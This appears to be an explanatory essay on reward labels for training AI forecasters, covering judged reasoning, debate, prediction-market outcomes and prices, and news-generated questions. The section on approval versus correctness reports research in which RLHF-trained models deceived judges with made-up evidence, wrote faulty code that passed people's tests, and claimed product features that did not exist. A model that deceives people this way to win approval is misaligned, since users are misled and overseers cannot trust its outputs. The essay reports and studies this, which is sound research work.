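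People accountable for accuracy received Brier scores as questions resolved. Those accountable for reasoning got a monthly score out of 100. Half of it measured effort, such as how often they updated forecasts and how many links they included in their explanations. The other half came from trained forecasters in a separate group, about eleven of whom rated each explanation on how useful it was and how well it applied the course. The third group's scores weighted accuracy and reasoning equally.

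The table shows the Brier score of each group's average forecast and how often a rater changed a forecast after reading one of the group's explanations. These Brier scores run from 0 to 2, so for yes-or-no questions they are twice as large as the ones used so far.

| Accountable for | Brier score | Readings that changed a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.330 | 10.6% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
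| Accuracy | 0.277 | 8.2% |

The group scored on reasoning wrote the most persuasive explanations and made the least accurate forecasts. When raters changed their forecasts, the forecasts improved by about the same amount whichever group wrote the explanation. The accuracy group's lead grew over the ten months, which suggests that its members were learning from results in ways the guidelines didn't capture. The difference was much smaller and barely significant between individual forecasters.

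In all three groups, people who reported following the course's guidelines more often were more accurate. Yet the group rewarded for good process was less accurate than the others. This may be because careful people both follow guidelines and forecast well, and rewarding people for following guidelines doesn't make them more careful. Similarly, a developer who rewards a model for reasoning that looks like a good forecaster's may not get more accurate forecasts.

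The result is weaker evidence against judging by reasoning than it first appears. Chang and colleagues tested only one scoring scheme, and they acknowledge that better guidelines might have closed the gap. A separate group with neither training nor accountability scored 0.411, much worse than the reasoning group, but the comparison is loose because its members were recruited differently. Rewarding reasoning may therefore still be better than rewarding nothing, which is the relevant comparison when the outcome will never be known. However, the researchers chose their measures of effort by checking which habits had correlated with accuracy in three earlier years of the tournament. To validate a scoring scheme for intervention questions in the same way, a developer would need many questions about interventions with measured effects.

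### When approval rises and correctness doesn't

Models under training can produce far more attempts than any forecaster, so training has many more chances to reinforce whatever judges like. Wen and colleagues measured this effect in 2024, using small models of the time and tasks with known answers. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. People who could consult the passage had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program and people had ten minutes to test it.

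For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on careful human judgements of similar arguments and the other on people's general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest available tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

After training, people's approval of the answers rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. People also became worse at spotting mistakes. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with the first reward model, from 47% to 70% with the general reward model, and from 30% to 48% for programs. After training, wrong answers contained more convincing made-up evidence and more consistent arguments. Faulty programs were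 harder to read but passed the tests that people wrote.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with actual correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore seems to come from the labels rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

Later work has found similar patterns. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF increased the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. In a simulated shopping task, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language measured, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). The increases were smaller on political questions, between about 4% and 10%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses when a bias in preference data carries over into the reward model and then into a model's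 behaviour. If councillors who already favour free buses prefer answers that agree with them, a model trained on their choices could learn to predict large effects for whichever policy the person asking seems to like.

The judges in Wen and colleagues' reading task could have found most mistakes with more time, because the passage contained the evidence. The bus question comes with no such passage, so a model could become steadily more convincing about free buses without becoming more accurate. (Long-range forecasts written to impress a grader raise the same concern.)

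### Showing the judge what happened next

If a persuasive answer can distort a judge's expectations, one remedy is to ask for the judgement after the consequences are known. Waiting for real consequences is slow, and letting people act on bad advice may harm them. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore simulates the consequences. The model gives its advice, a simulated user acts on it, and another model, called a world model, predicts what happens. The judge rates the advice after seeing this simulated outcome.

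An example shows why this can help. Suppose the council values free buses at +10 if traffic falls by at least 5% and at −5 if it doesn't. After reading a cautious answer, the judge puts the chance of such a fall at 0.4, so the policy looks worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 1. An enthusiastic answer raises the judge's estimate to 0.8, and the policy now looks worth 7. If the judge rates the answer immediately, the enthusiastic answer gets the higher rating. If the judge first sees outcomes from a world model that puts the chance at 0.3, those outcomes are worth −0.5 on average, whichever answer persuaded the council. Exaggerating then no longer improves the rating, provided the world model never sees the answer.

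Liang and colleagues tested the method mainly on a simulated shop. A customer wants a certain feature, such as an 8K television, but only the chatbot can see which of three products have it. Training on immediate ratings led the chatbot to claim features that the products lacked. In the hindsight version, the customer rated the advice after learning whether the purchase had the desired feature. A large language model played the customer and supplied the ratings used in training.

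They then had 200 people use chatbots trained in the two ways. Before people learned what they had bought, satisfaction was almost the same, at 3.74 out of 5 for the immediate-feedback chatbot and 3.69 for the hindsight chatbot. Afterwards, it fell to 2.65 for the immediate-feedback chatbot but was 3.71 for the hindsight chatbot. Of the people who used the immediate-feedback chatbot, 64% regretted their purchase, compared with 23% for the hindsight chatbot. On a scale where −1 means buying something without the required feature and 1 means getting the cheapest suitable product, the immediate-feedback chatbot averaged −0.16 and the hindsight chatbot 0.43.

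In the shop, a list of product features determines whether the television is 8K, and the simulator can look it up. For the buses, the world model would have to predict correctly how traffic responds to free fares, which is what the council is trying to find out. Suppose the true chance of a 5% fall is 0.6, which makes the policy worth 4. With the world model's estimate of 0.3, the policy's average value still comes out at −0.5, so the judge will reward advice against a good policy. Liang and colleagues point out that errors in the world model don't give the chatbot a reason to mislead people, since the chatbot can't influence those errors, but the errors still end up in the labels. They also warn that simple simulations may be inadequate when causes unfold over many stages, as they would in a city's transport system.

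### Helping the judge

Another remedy is to help the judge through debate, in which two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and the judge decides who is right. Each debater is meant to expose the other's errors, so that the judge can decide correctly while knowing less than the debaters.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people in total, plus many more with AI judges. Judges chose between two claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only funded exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the claims in three turns of up to 100 words. Judges answered before and after reading the debate.

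Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. Guessing would have scored 50%, so judges still made many mistakes. Other judges questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the true claim in some sessions and the false one in others. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference well within chance. Taking a weighted vote of several judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports an earlier experiment in which debate improved people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9 points, to 70.1%, while a single adviser didn't help.

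Results for AI judges were mixed. Without instructions about prior beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that fall could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues found no comparable gains in most of their settings with AI judges. The performance of AI judges matters for training because human judges are too slow to score millions of answers.

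*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic helps an AI judge produce better reward labels. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a second model criticised the solution, and a weaker judge marked it right or wrong. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models, mostly by stopping the judge from approving wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. A single critique worked about as well as a longer exchange.

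All of these questions had known answers, because researchers can't calculate a judge's accuracy without them. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, one debater always defended the truth, and evidence for it existed. In a debate about the buses, neither side would know the answer. A critic might still point out that a city cited as a success had also raised its parking charges, which would help the judge a lot. No one has tested whether the judge would then be closer to the right number. Researchers could test this by holding debates about experiments that are finished but not yet published. The same experiments would let developers check beforehand that the critic is more accurate than the judge, as Elasky and colleagues advise.

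## Resolved prediction-market questions as rewards

Prediction markets settle questions by what happens rather than by which answer sounds best. Traders on a site such as Polymarket buy shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 30 cents means traders as a group consider the event about 30% likely, since anyone who thought it more likely could expect to profit by buying. When the outcome is known, the site records it and pays the winners. A resolved question therefore has two possible labels, the outcome and the price at any earlier moment.

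Both are labels for P(Y). A market on the bus question would pay out on December's traffic count, whatever had caused the change.

### Ten thousand closed questions

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, arranged in chronological order, using the outcomes as rewards.

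1. They picked a random date between the question's opening and its scheduled close.
2. They retrieved news headlines from before that date and gave them to the model along with the question.
3. The model made several attempts, each with written reasoning and a probability.
4. Each attempt earned its Brier score with a minus sign as a reward. An attempt without a readable probability earned −1, the worst possible reward.
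5. The training algorithm made the better-rewarded attempts more likely, and the model moved on to the next question.

The model saw each question only once, because a second pass would have taught it the answers instead of how to forecast.

The test set had 1,265 later questions. A question such as "Will X happen before July?" can resolve early only if the answer is yes, so a set of questions resolved by May contains too many yeses. Turtel and colleagues therefore kept only questions whose scheduled closing date had passed. They also dropped questions whose headlines leaked information about the future.

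In a second experiment, they mixed in a much larger set of questions that software had written and answered automatically. The paper gives the number of these questions as both 100,000 and 90,000. The discussion of training questions generated from old news covers how such questions are made. The table shows Brier scores on the test set and the calibration error, which is the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies across ten groups of forecasts.

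| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained on 10,000 questions | 0.199 | 0.067 |
| Trained on the larger set, seven runs combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training closed about two-fifths of the gap between the original model and the market. The lead over o1, a much larger model, is small but statistically significant. The 0.199 and 0.190 results differ in both the number of questions and the number of runs. Combining several forecasts usually helps by itself, as it does with human crowds, and the paper doesn't describe combining forecasts for o1.

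### Making money with a worse forecast

Turtel and colleagues also simulated trading on the model's forecasts. For each test question, they bought one share on whichever side the forecast implied was underpriced, paid an extra cent for fees and held the share until the question resolved. Trading on the model's forecasts made $52 on $433 staked, while trading on o1's made $39.

A forecaster can be less accurate than the market and still profit from betting against it, because the forecast only has to fall on the same side of the price as the true probability. Suppose the price is 0.50, the true probability is 0.6 and the model forecasts 0.9. The market's error is much smaller than the model's, but the model buys "yes" and gains ten cents per share on average, before the fee.

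Luck probably doesn't explain the whole profit. If all the prices had been right and the outcomes independent, chance would have moved the total by about $14 in a typical run, and fees would have made the expected total slightly negative. But several Polymarket questions often depend on the same match or speech, so chance would move the total by more than that. Luck could more easily explain the $13 lead over o1 than the profit.

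Almost all the profit came from questions priced between 40 and 60 cents. On those, the model's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. When prices were near 0 or 100 cents, betting against the market did no better than chance. The simulation assumes that a trader can always buy at the last quoted price plus a cent, and it includes every question with any trading. In a thinly traded market, a real trader's purchases would push the price up. So the model seems to have picked up some information that the prices didn't reflect, but this doesn't mean anyone could earn 12% on a large sum.

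### Outcome or price?

Turtel and colleagues rewarded closeness to the outcome, but they could have used the market price instead. Lee and colleagues analyse this choice in their paper on training forecasters. They say a forecaster should aim for the hidden probability, which is the unobserved chance of the event given the situation on the question date. An outcome is an unbiased estimate of this probability, because events with a hidden probability of 0.3 happen 30% of the time, but a single outcome is very noisy. A market price is less noisy, but it may be biased if traders share a mistake. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a 2026 survey, likewise describes the choice as a trade-off between variance and bias.

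An invented example shows how the trade-off works. Say that a group of similar questions all have a true probability of 0.3. Market prices for them are too high by 0.05 on average, and each price also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Someone estimates the probability by averaging either the outcomes or the prices of N such questions. The expected squared errors are

- outcomes: 0.3 × 0.7 / N = 0.21 / N
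- prices: 0.05² + 0.1² / N = 0.0025 + 0.01 / N

| Comparable questions | Error from outcomes | Error from prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2100 | 0.0125 |
| 10 | 0.0210 | 0.0035 |
| 80 | 0.0026 | 0.0026 |
| 1,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0025 |

With a single question, the price is far better than the outcome. The two errors are equal at 80 questions, and beyond that outcomes are better, because averaging prices can't remove a shared bias, just as with human forecasters. That number depends heavily on the size of the bias. It would be 500 if prices were off by only 0.02, and 20 if they were off by 0.1.

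A model doesn't see the same question many times during training, so deciding which questions are comparable takes judgement. Some patterns recur across thousands of questions. For example, politicians often miss their own deadlines, and most things stay the same from one month to the next. A model can learn these patterns well from outcomes, but it learns much less about anything that appears in only a handful of questions.

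The United States elects a president every four years, so 80 such elections would take 320 years. Elections in other countries add cases, but Lee and colleagues point out that each has its own context. Rare events such as the month-long bus strike need even more cases. Suppose traders put the strike's chance at 1.5% when it is really 1%, and the prices have no individual errors. Outcomes would give a better estimate only with about 400 comparable cities. About four of those cities would have the strike. For such events the price is likely to remain the better label, if a market exists.

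Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, makes a more general argument for using market prices. He gives the example of forecasting whether a fair die will land on six. The correct forecast is 1/6, but the outcome is always 0 or 1, so the correct forecast never gets the highest reward. In the one case in six where the die lands on six, it gets a lower reward than an unfounded forecast of 100%.

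To see how much this noise matters, Levy trained a small model on arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. In one version, he based the reward on the correct answer. In another, he treated the answer as a percentage, drew a yes or no at random with that probability, and based the reward on the draw. With one set of draws, the model performed closer to the one trained on correct answers than to one given no useful feedback. With another set, it performed closer to the one given no useful feedback. Noisy labels can therefore work, but when there are few of them, the results may depend on luck.

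Levy trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the current prices of 512 heavily traded Polymarket questions, and its forecasts then came closer to market prices than those of the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This main result is harder to interpret because he had trained the model to match market prices. Testing its forecasts against outcomes could show whether it had learned to forecast or mainly to imitate traders.

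A model that learns only from market prices will have difficulty beating them, as will any model that imitates people and is meant to outperform them. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend using both prices and outcomes as labels. A developer can reward forecasts for being close to the outcome and penalise them for straying far from the price, with a smaller penalty in markets that have few participants. Halawi and colleagues had already combined the two by keeping only reasoning whose forecasts beat the crowd without straying far from it. The best mixture is unknown because it depends on a bias that nobody can measure without many outcomes.

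### Why forecasts drift towards 0 and 1

The Brier score rewards honest probabilities on average, but each question in the training set has only one outcome. If a model trains on the same questions repeatedly, it gets the best possible reward by forecasting exactly 0 or 1 for each question to match its outcome. Lee and colleagues regard this as a special weakness of forecasting, because a forecaster can earn a high reward by being bold and lucky, whereas a difficult maths problem is hard to answer correctly without sound reasoning. Once bold forecasts earn a model high rewards, it has less to gain from searching and reasoning carefully.

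Even a single pass can make a model overconfident if the training algorithm rescales the rewards. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a popular algorithm, compares several attempts at the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so that easy and hard questions have a similar influence on training.

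Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.8 and the model makes two forecasts, 0.75 and 0.85. Both are off by 0.05, so training should not favour either one.

- If the event happens, the rewards are −0.0625 and −0.0225, so the bolder attempt is ahead by 0.04.
- If it doesn't happen, the rewards are −0.5625 and −0.7225, so the bolder attempt is behind by 0.16.

The first case is four times as likely, but the second has a gap four times as large, so the two cancel out. Dividing by the standard deviation makes both gaps the same size. The bolder attempt then scores higher four times out of five and loses by the same margin the fifth time, so training pushes the forecast upwards. The same thing happens at 0.9, and the forecast keeps rising towards 1.

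Turtel and colleagues found that after training with standard GRPO, 39.3% of their model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. The model gave a probability of 0.000 that Donald Trump would use the word "Ukraine" at least 20 times in a press appearance with the French president. When the team left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%, but the model sometimes switched between English and Chinese or wrote gibberish. The team added penalties for such text and for missing explanations, which reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

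### What a constant guess earns

A model that answers 0.5 to every question gets a Brier score of 0.25 without any knowledge of the world. That is three-quarters of the way from the worst possible score, 1, to a perfect score, 0. If 30% of the questions resolve to yes, a constant forecast of 0.3 scores 0.21. Part of a model's apparent improvement at forecasting may therefore come from learning how often the answer is yes.

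For this reason, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which tests models on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions, compares each model's score with that of a forecast based only on how often the questions resolved yes. Turtel and colleagues don't report that comparison, so it is unclear how much of their model's improvement that frequency would explain. A rule such as always buying "no" would also have been a useful comparison in the trading simulation.

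The incentive to play safe is worse when a model has to give an answer as well as a probability. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training on questions without a list of options. If the model gives its answer a very low probability, its Brier score is almost the same whether the answer is right or wrong, so it has little reason to look for a better one. Adding a separate reward for correct answers encouraged the model to guess on hard questions and improved its accuracy without worsening its Brier score.

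Lee and colleagues suggest adding rewards for good reasoning or for forecasts on related smaller questions. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) applies the first idea to 680 forecasting questions, using another language model to score each stretch of work against a rubric. These scores are available immediately and give more information about each step than a single outcome can. But they are again judgements of quality, so the model being trained may learn to get high scores from the judge without reasoning better.

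### New questions every day

Turtel and colleagues' model had to rely on the headlines it was given. Several projects in 2026 let the model search for evidence during training, so the reward also affects what it searches for.

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on questions about events that haven't happened yet. The system collects about 2,000 possible questions a day from 72 websites and keeps 500, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain two-degree range. At 20:00, the model searches the web and forecasts events due the next day. The system stores the model's searches, reasoning and probabilities. At 20:30 the following evening, it looks up the outcomes, calculates the Brier rewards and updates the model. Because the model searches before the outcomes exist, the system doesn't need to filter answers out of the search results.

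The system discarded about 36% of the questions because they had no retrievable outcome the next evening. That left roughly 320 labels a day, or 2,600 over the eight-day experiment. The discarded questions are probably not a random sample, since they include postponed and cancelled events. A model trained on the rest may therefore learn too little about delays.

Han and colleagues trained three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They tested each day's saved version of the models on the same 500 questions, and accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved over the eight days. Learning how often the answer is yes could also account for part of this improvement. However, the trained models also did better on a separate test with multiple-choice and numerical questions, where this shortcut wouldn't help much.

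Two features limit what the experiment can show about forecasting in general. The questions resolve within a day, so a model gets no practice predicting slow developments. The models could also find prediction-market prices while searching, and a model that learns to earn the reward by looking up prices may be no better at questions without a market.

### Does a margin of 0.002 mean anything?

*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian et al., 2026) trained an open model on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions without showing it the market prices. The model has 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time. It could run up to three searches per question, and filters removed pages published after the forecast date. On 265 test questions, the trained model had a Brier score of 0.254, while Claude Opus 4.5 had 0.256 with the same tools. The paper concludes that its model outperformed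 every frontier model tested, at about 5% of the cost.

The paper gives no confidence interval for this difference, but the comparison between Turtel and colleagues' model and o1 allows a rough estimate of the standard error. Those two models' scores differed by 0.011 on 1,265 questions, with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05, which implies that the difference on a single question had a standard deviation of about 0.15 to 0.2. If the same holds here, the standard error on 265 questions is at least about 0.15 / √265 ≈ 0.009, more than four times the margin of 0.002. Distinguishing a true difference of this size from luck would take more than 20,000 questions.

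Afifi and colleagues put more emphasis on a preselected set of 104 questions with prices between 0.30 and 0.70. The trained model led by 0.007 on these questions, but with so few of them, that is only about half a standard error. On the full test set, it led three other models by 0.019 to 0.032, and the largest of these leads is probably not due to chance.

A more serious problem is that both scores are worse than 0.25, the score for answering 0.5 to every question. A model that refused to answer would also have beaten both, because the scoring counts a missing forecast as 0.5. The team had deliberately made the questions hard by excluding those with a price below 0.10 or above 0.90, but market prices still scored 0.189 on them.

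After training, the model answered nearly every question instead of 79%, its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and it searched less. But when Afifi and colleagues let the models see market prices, scores improved by between 0.04 and 0.075, several times more than from any training they measured, including training on thousands of past outcomes.

### Comparing ways to train

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, provide the most informative comparison because they tried several methods on one model, GLM-4.5-Air. Their own method, AlphaBet, makes fuller use of each outcome by having the model forecast the same event on about four different dates. The model searches the news available on each date and receives a reward for every forecast once the event resolves. The training set has 1,028 Polymarket events and 3,965 event-date pairs.

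The table gives results on 230 later events from *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), which also supplies the search tools. Many questions have more than two options, and the Brier score adds up the squared errors across all the options. The paper explains that an even guess among K options then scores 1 − 1/K. These scores are therefore not comparable with the earlier ones.

| Method | Brier score | Most likely option correct |
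|---|---|---|
| Even guess | 0.771 | 22.9% |
| No extra training | 0.731 | 41.6% |
| Better procedure for searching and updating, no training | 0.671 | 45.8% |
| OpenForecaster, trained on articles chosen beforehand | 0.765 | 42.8% |
| AlphaBet, one date per event | 0.668 | 47.2% |
| AlphaBet, several dates, with notes carried forward | 0.630 | 49.3% |
| AlphaBet, several dates, without notes | 0.626 | 50.5% |

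Training on one date per event did no better than giving the untrained model a good procedure, but training on several dates did clearly better. The gain was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead, where the score fell by 0.072, compared with 0.017 in the last three days. Extra dates let the model practise with different amounts of evidence and require no additional waiting, but they don't make the outcome less noisy, since all four forecasts share it.

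OpenForecaster barely beat a 50-50 guess here. Ye and colleagues think this is because it learned from articles that someone else had selected. Consistent with this, it searched less than the untrained model. On their second set of questions, it improved on the untrained model, though less than AlphaBet did, so its poor result here may partly reflect this particular test.

To find out what AlphaBet had learned, Ye and colleagues gave articles found by the trained and untrained models to several readers, including models from other companies. Every reader forecast slightly better with the trained model's articles, by 0.011 to 0.016. The gain was much larger, about 0.06, when the trained model replaced the untrained one as the forecaster and the articles stayed the same. It was still 0.035 when the trained model had no articles to read. Much of the improvement may therefore come from better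 general habits, such as avoiding overconfidence.

They also confirmed the problem with rescaled rewards. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation made the model's probabilities worse but left the share of correct top choices about the same, so a developer who checked only that share would have missed the damage.

AlphaBet came close to Claude Sonnet 4.6's score of 0.624, but every model compared did worse than the market. AlphaBet's probability for the correct option was on average (geometric mean) about two-thirds of the market's.

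### Where AI forecasters stand

Since then, AI systems have started to win open competitions. The Hindustan Times reported that on 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. AIs also took second and fifth place. The questions covered subjects such as the price of Brent crude and whether American states or EU countries would restrict data centres.

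There is little evidence that training on resolved questions explains this. According to the article, these forecasters use the same general language models as other AI products, and their developers add data and instructions. Some combine models from different companies and have them debate. The British start-up Mantic provides paywalled datasets. The winner, Jeffrey Liang, beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. He estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his system, which makes large-scale training unlikely.

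Some developers use resolved questions as labels, though not always to change a model's parameters. They give a system a snapshot of old data, let it forecast a past event, and see which instructions or sources would have worked best. Mantic has also trained a model on resolved questions. Afifi and colleagues summarise work in which Jeen and others fine-tuned OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions and got slightly better results than Gemini 3 Pro. Training added 7 points to the model's score when it had research to read and 3 points when it didn't. Public accounts don't show how much such training contributes to Mantic's tournament results.

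Whether AI systems match the best human forecasters is less settled than the Cup result. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, published an analysis suggesting that AI systems had matched superforecasters on a changing set of questions. Unless superforecasters answer every new set, the comparison has to adjust for each set's difficulty, and a small error in the adjustment could change which side appears to be ahead. The people who enter the Metaculus Cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the Cup covers only four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks people still have an edge on questions that take years to resolve, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this properly.

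## Training questions generated from old news

Newspapers report far more events than traders bet on, and a developer can turn those reports into labels without waiting for outcomes. She takes an article from last year, writes a question answered in it, and dates the question days or weeks before the article. The answer in the article becomes the label. A model whose training text ends before the question's date has to forecast the event, because its training text contains no reports of the outcome.

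Early projects relied on people to write the questions. ForecastQA, a dataset from USC INK Lab, has 10,392 forecasting questions that crowdworkers wrote and checked. To answer each question, a model may read only articles published before a set date. Language models now write such questions for a few cents each, so the number of articles no longer limits the number of labels much. The main limits are now the quality of the questions and what the model already knows.

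### From 250,000 articles to 52,000 questions

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, released in December 2025, describes a dataset of this kind called OpenForesight and a model trained on it, OpenForecaster. A later version of the paper, *Curating the Future*, appeared at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. The team began with 248,321 articles published between June 2023 and April 2025 by Forbes, CNN, the Hindustan Times, Deutsche Welle and the Irish Times.

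1. One language model, DeepSeek-v3, read each article and wrote three questions. Each came with some background, a rule for resolving it and an answer of one to three words from the article.
2. Another model, Llama-4-Maverick, checked that the question looked ahead, that the article settled it and that only one answer was correct.
3. If several questions from one article passed, the same model picked the best one, favouring those that mattered to the most people.
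4. It then searched the background and the resolution rule for hints of the answer and rewrote them.
5. A program discarded questions that still contained the answer word for word. The team also removed questions with numerical answers and those that resolved before 2024.

| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Written by the first model | 744,963 |
| Passed the check | 295,274 |
| Best question from each article | 157,260 |
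| Hints removed | 150,500 |
| Suitable type of answer | 62,279 |
| Resolved in 2024 or later | 52,183 |

Questions most often failed the check because the article didn't clearly establish the answer. The training set cost about $2,200 to make, or four cents per question. To test the labels, the team gave a third model the questions with their source articles, and it answered 95% correctly.

More than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer before rewriting, despite instructions not to include it. The table shows how rewriting works, using an invented draft with typical leaks and a finished question slightly reworded from one of the team's own examples.

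| Part | Draft (invented) | Finished question |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Who will become Ukraine's next prime minister by 17 July 2025? | Unchanged |
| Background | Parliament will vote on the nomination of Yulia Svyrydenko. | Parliament will vote to appoint a new prime minister. |
| Answer format | Full name, for example "Yulia Svyrydenko" | Full name, as in parliament's announcement |
| Label | Yulia Svyrydenko | Unchanged |

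The rewriting model was instructed not to change the question itself, so any hints in it remained. This question reveals that Ukraine will have a new prime minister by 17 July, which a forecaster in early June could not have assumed. Another is about who will give Harvard one week to produce records on its exchange visitors. Training on that question can teach a model to guess which official will act, but not to estimate how likely it was that anyone would.

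### Scoring answers in free text

Many market questions allow only yes or no, so a model with bad reasoning still gets about half of them right. For OpenForesight's open-ended questions, the model gives a short answer and the probability q that it is correct, and a separate model judges whether the answer means the same as the label. This method, called answer matching, should accept "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" when the label is "Geoffrey Hinton", which an exact text comparison would reject. The team used different matching models in training and testing, in case OpenForecaster had learned to exploit the one used in training. The two matching models agreed on about 97% of answers, and human checkers agreed with their decisions more than 95% of the time.

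The reward has the two parts already mentioned in connection with prediction markets. The model earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It also earns 1 − (1 − q)² if it is right and −q² if it is wrong, which is a version of the Brier score with higher values better. If the answer has a true chance p of being correct, the expected total is

p + 2pq − q².

This is highest when q equals p, so the model still does best by giving its honest probability, and its expected reward is then p + p². Without the first part, the expected reward would be only p². A guess with a 10% chance of being right would then earn 0.01 on average, barely more than the 0 for answering "Unknown" with a probability of 0. With both parts, the same guess earns 0.11. In the team's tests, a model trained only on the Brier part answered "Unknown" to about 40% of questions, and adding the first part cut this to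 about 4%.

### What the questions taught

The team compared three versions of the training data on the same 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B. Training on 30,000 uncurated questions made its forecasts worse. Training on 30,000 questions with leaked answers removed improved them, and training on 10,000 questions that had passed all the filters improved them more. The first model probably learned to look for the answer in the question's own text, which doesn't help when the answer isn't there. If so, generating more of these four-cent labels without filtering them would not have helped.

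OpenForecaster came from training the same model on the full dataset and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. The model could read up to five passages from a news archive, all published at least a month before the question's resolution date. The test had 302 questions about May to August 2025, drawn from five other news outlets and checked by hand.

OpenForecaster answered 33% of these correctly. On the Brier part of the score, it beat GPT-OSS-120B, which has about fifteen times as many parameters. It was also more accurate than the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 but slightly less accurate than the other large models. On 86 questions from FutureX, an outside benchmark, it had the highest accuracy of all the models compared. It did less well on 449 Metaculus questions, where it beat DeepSeek-R1 but finished far behind GPT-OSS-120B. (Ye and colleagues' version, retrained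 on market questions, also had mixed results.)

The model partly learned to be less confident. One question asked which country would face a new 25% American tariff, and the label was India. Before training, the model answered South Korea with a probability of 0.85. Halfway through training, it gave the same answer with a probability of 0.6. By the end, its answer was still wrong, but it gave that answer a probability of only 0.3. Calibration also improved on tests of science and general knowledge, which don't involve forecasting. On a separate set of questions from the Guardian, accuracy on world news rose from 22% to 33%, though with only 20 questions. Accuracy on sport stayed about the same.

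The skill depended partly on the format of the question. In a smaller experiment, training on 20,000 free-text questions raised the Brier part of the score from −0.009 to 0.086 on similar questions but didn't improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions. Training on 20,000 yes-or-no questions raised the free-text score only to 0.004. If training transfers this poorly between question formats about the same kind of news, a developer shouldn't assume it transfers to questions about interventions.

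### Writing the question before looking up the answer

OpenForesight generates each question from an article that already contains the outcome. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the Polymarket experiment by some of the same researchers, instead freezes a news archive at a certain date and uses only that archive to generate a yes-or-no question about something that should be settled later. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then uses later sources to determine the answer. The researchers discard the question if the model can't determine the answer with high confidence.

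They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 5,120 such questions, with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025. The model made four attempts at each question. Its reward for each attempt was the logarithmic score, with the sign reversed so that higher values are better. A forecast of 0.9 earns −0.11 if the event happens and −2.30 if it doesn't. To avoid infinite penalties, the team kept forecasts between 0.001 and 0.999, which makes −6.9 the worst possible reward. They subtracted the average reward of the four attempts from each attempt's reward but did not divide by the standard deviation, because dividing had pushed forecasts to extremes in the Polymarket experiment.

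The test questions had forecast dates from February 2025 onwards. The table gives results on 293 human-written Metaculus questions and 500 generated ones.

| Forecaster | Metaculus: Brier score | Metaculus: calibration error | Generated: Brier score | Generated: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Median of seven forecasts from it | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
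| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |

On Metaculus questions, training lowered the Brier score by 27% and halved the calibration error. The lead over the much larger model is probably too large to be due to chance. The people who wrote the Metaculus questions did not help make the training data, so the model had not merely adapted to the quirks of its question generator.

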